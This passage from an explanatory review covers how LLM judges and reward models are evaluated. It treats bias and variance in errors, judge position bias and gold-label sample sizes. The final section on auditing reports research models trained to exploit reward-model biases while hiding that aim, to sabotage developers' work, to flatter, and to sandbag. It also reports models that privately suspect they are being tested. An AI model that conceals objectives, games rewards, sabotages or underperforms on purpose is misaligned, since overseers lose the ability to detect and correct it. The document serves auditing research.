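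Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest. In a synthetic task that trained models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function step by step, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance.

These results are evidence against the simple view that, as models improve, noise fades and the remaining failures become more systematic. On a long task, a strong model that fails once may well succeed on the next attempt.

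The measure is a share, though, so it doesn't depend on the total amount of error. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as almost entirely incoherent, and asks why that should be reassuring. The post also objects that the paper ignores AI systems that deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a system would count as a bias-dominated failure because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions.

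The share of error due to bias also depends on how developers use a model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If variance caused 80% of a model's error and bias caused the other 20%, averaging 32 answers would raise the share due to bias to 89% without changing the amount of bias.

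For cheap feedback, what matters most is which tasks Hägele and colleagues chose. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that badly specified rewards played no meaningful part in the errors. They worry that where a reward is badly specified, the resulting bias would dominate as more capable models eliminate the other errors. Feedback from a biased judge is a badly specified reward, so this concern applies to it.

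Variance between runs is also different from label noise, which enters during training, before the model's weights are fixed. If a few mislabelled pairs teach a reward model to overrate puns, it will overrate them every time, so a developer who sampled it repeatedly would classify the effect of this noise as bias. A policy trained on perfect labels can still answer differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. To measure label noise as variance, the developer would have to retrain the model on new samples of labels, as in the worked example.

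### Changing one thing on purpose

Counterfactual pairs, such as those that exposed reward models' bias toward jargon, don't need human judgement when the right verdict can't depend on the feature that changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order in which judges saw two answers. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest judges tested, still changed 14.7%. Adding votes does little to correct this kind of error. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

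A counterfactual test can show that a judge rewards a feature such as length, but not that it rewards length too much, because longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated removing a judge's preference for a feature. In its standard setting, the correction did more harm than good once the correlation between the feature and true quality exceeded 0.5. With a weak bias, the threshold was 0.22. The paper proposes using 40 trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction.

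Counterfactual tests also require someone to think of the feature to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this step. It starts with 50 preference pairs and proposes reasons for each of a reward model's choices. It keeps a reason only if the reward model contradicted a clear human preference on that pair and changing the feature in either direction shifted the model's scores as predicted. A language model then combines the remaining reasons into a list of likely biases. With so few pairs, it would miss most biases that rarely affect a choice.

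A counterfactual test cannot show whether a bias came from the labels or from the learner. Training two reward models on the same labels, but from different base models, helps to separate these causes. If only one reward model favours lists, the difference comes from the base models. If both do, training on different labels would help to show whether the cause is the labels or something the base models share. The search through every one-word answer doesn't require choosing a feature to test, but it covers only very short answers.

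### Checking the policy's own outputs

Gold labels provide an outside reference, which most of these tests lack. If experts judge the policy's current outputs instead of a fixed test set, the check also covers the unfamiliar answers that optimisation favours. It shows that there is an error, but not what caused it.

Errors that judges share can be cheap to find this way. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. The chance that a random check of n items contains no such error is

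(1 − 0.091)ⁿ

The chance of finding no errors is 62% when checking 5 items against gold labels, but only 0.8% when checking 50. Even one error among the 50 would be strong evidence of a shared problem, because if the judges erred independently, only about 1% of such checks would find one. Comparing the judges with each other can't reveal errors they all make, but these errors recur often enough that a small number of gold labels can.

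Rarer errors take more labels to find. A developer needs about 3/p labels to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, where p is the error rate. That is roughly 30 labels for the unanimous judges, 300 if the rate is 1%, and 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

Optimisation can make an error easier to find by making it more common. In Luo and colleagues' stacking task, the robot stacked the wrong block 20% of the time before training and 69% after. A check of five attempts would miss the error 33% of the time before training, but only 0.3% of the time after. But a developer who waits for training to make the error more common finds it only once the policy has learned it.

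The gold labels also have to be much more accurate than ordinary ones. Suppose the judges choose between two answers, and a random quarter of the gold labels are wrong, about the rate estimated for HH-RLHF. Perfect judges would then disagree with the labels on 25% of items, and judges with a 9.1% error rate would disagree on almost 30%. A developer would need about 400 labels, instead of 50, to detect this difference at two standard errors, and would also have to know exactly how often the gold labels are wrong. If the people who provide the gold labels make the same mistake as the judges, more labels won't reveal it.

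### How many gold labels a judge can save

Measuring an error rate takes more labels than discovering that an error exists. With fifty gold labels, the estimate of the unanimous judges' error rate would be roughly 9%, give or take 8 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference is one way to get a more precise estimate from the same number of gold labels, by adding a judge's verdicts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another. If θ is the true share of good answers, a judge will on average approve a share of

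J × θ + (false positive rate)

where J is 1 minus the judge's false positive and false negative rates, as it was for automatic checkers. A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones has J = 0.7. It would approve 83% of answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 48% from a model that is right 40% of the time. Once a gold-labelled sample has provided the judge's two error rates, the developer can solve the equation for θ.

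The judge's error rates can differ from one model to the next, so each new model needs its own gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many a judge can save. They proved that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make a random sample of gold labels worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. This gives the limit that Kohli cites, under which a judge can at best double the value of each gold label.

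Suppose a model's answers and a judge's verdicts are each right 90% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects as many good answers as it wrongly accepts bad ones. The judge then rejects 10% of the answers, but only half of those are wrong. Its verdicts are therefore a weak guide to which answers are wrong, and adding them makes 100 gold labels only about as informative as 125.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark where experts compare chatbot answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

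High agreement with gold labels doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. A judge that agrees with them 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so agreement alone guarantees the right ranking only for models more than 30 points apart. Dorner and colleagues graded Claude on MMLU using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key. They also graded imaginary models that matched Claude except for extra correct answers. Grading with this key ranked the models in reverse order of their true accuracy.

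The limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, which is possible because some tasks are much easier to judge than to do. The proof covers only estimates of an average from randomly chosen outputs, so it doesn't apply when a judge searches for individual failures by picking suspicious outputs and people check only those.

### Searching for unknown faults

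An audit is a search for faults that nobody has specified in advance. Researchers test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective.

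Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring responses higher if they recommend films. Then they used preference pairs to teach it to exploit most of these biases. The model also began to exploit biases the pairs did not cover, so it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

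When Marks and colleagues gave the original model the start of a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of its continuations revealed information about the biases. This indirect questioning almost never worked on the replica. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model contained a feature that became active when the replica exploited a bias. No team has tried to solve the puzzle with this feature, so its practical value is unclear.

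Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gave the original puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents tended to fixate on early guesses, and they relied heavily on interpretability tools and searching the model's training data. Another agent built a test for a behaviour that researchers had already named, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two tasks involved different behaviours, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a repeated error is much easier to detect once someone knows what to look for.

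In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe another model's internal activity in words. Agents that read these descriptions outperformed other agents at auditing Marks and colleagues' model, and could succeed without its training data. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so auditors have to check them by other means.

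Researchers used the same tool to trace a real fault to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. In effect, they found a systematic label error by examining the model rather than the data.

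Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*, planting 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could make ten guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0%. Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because targets often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a later version of this steering tool had success rates of about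 83% to 91% on two groups of the models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

How a model had learned the behaviour mattered as much as the tools the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. Most alignment training uses examples or ratings instead of descriptions, so the lower figure may better indicate how well the agent would find faults that arise by accident.

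Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Using these, a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

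The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but averaging hid the evidence because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Deliberate concealment makes audits harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably identify models that underperformed on purpose. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected this without saying so.

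All the success rates come from planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that they may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A natural bias, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, should be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. But it may be spread more widely through the model than a behaviour added by brief fine-tuning, which would make it harder to locate with interpretability tools. Developers also can't count the faults an audit has missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults.
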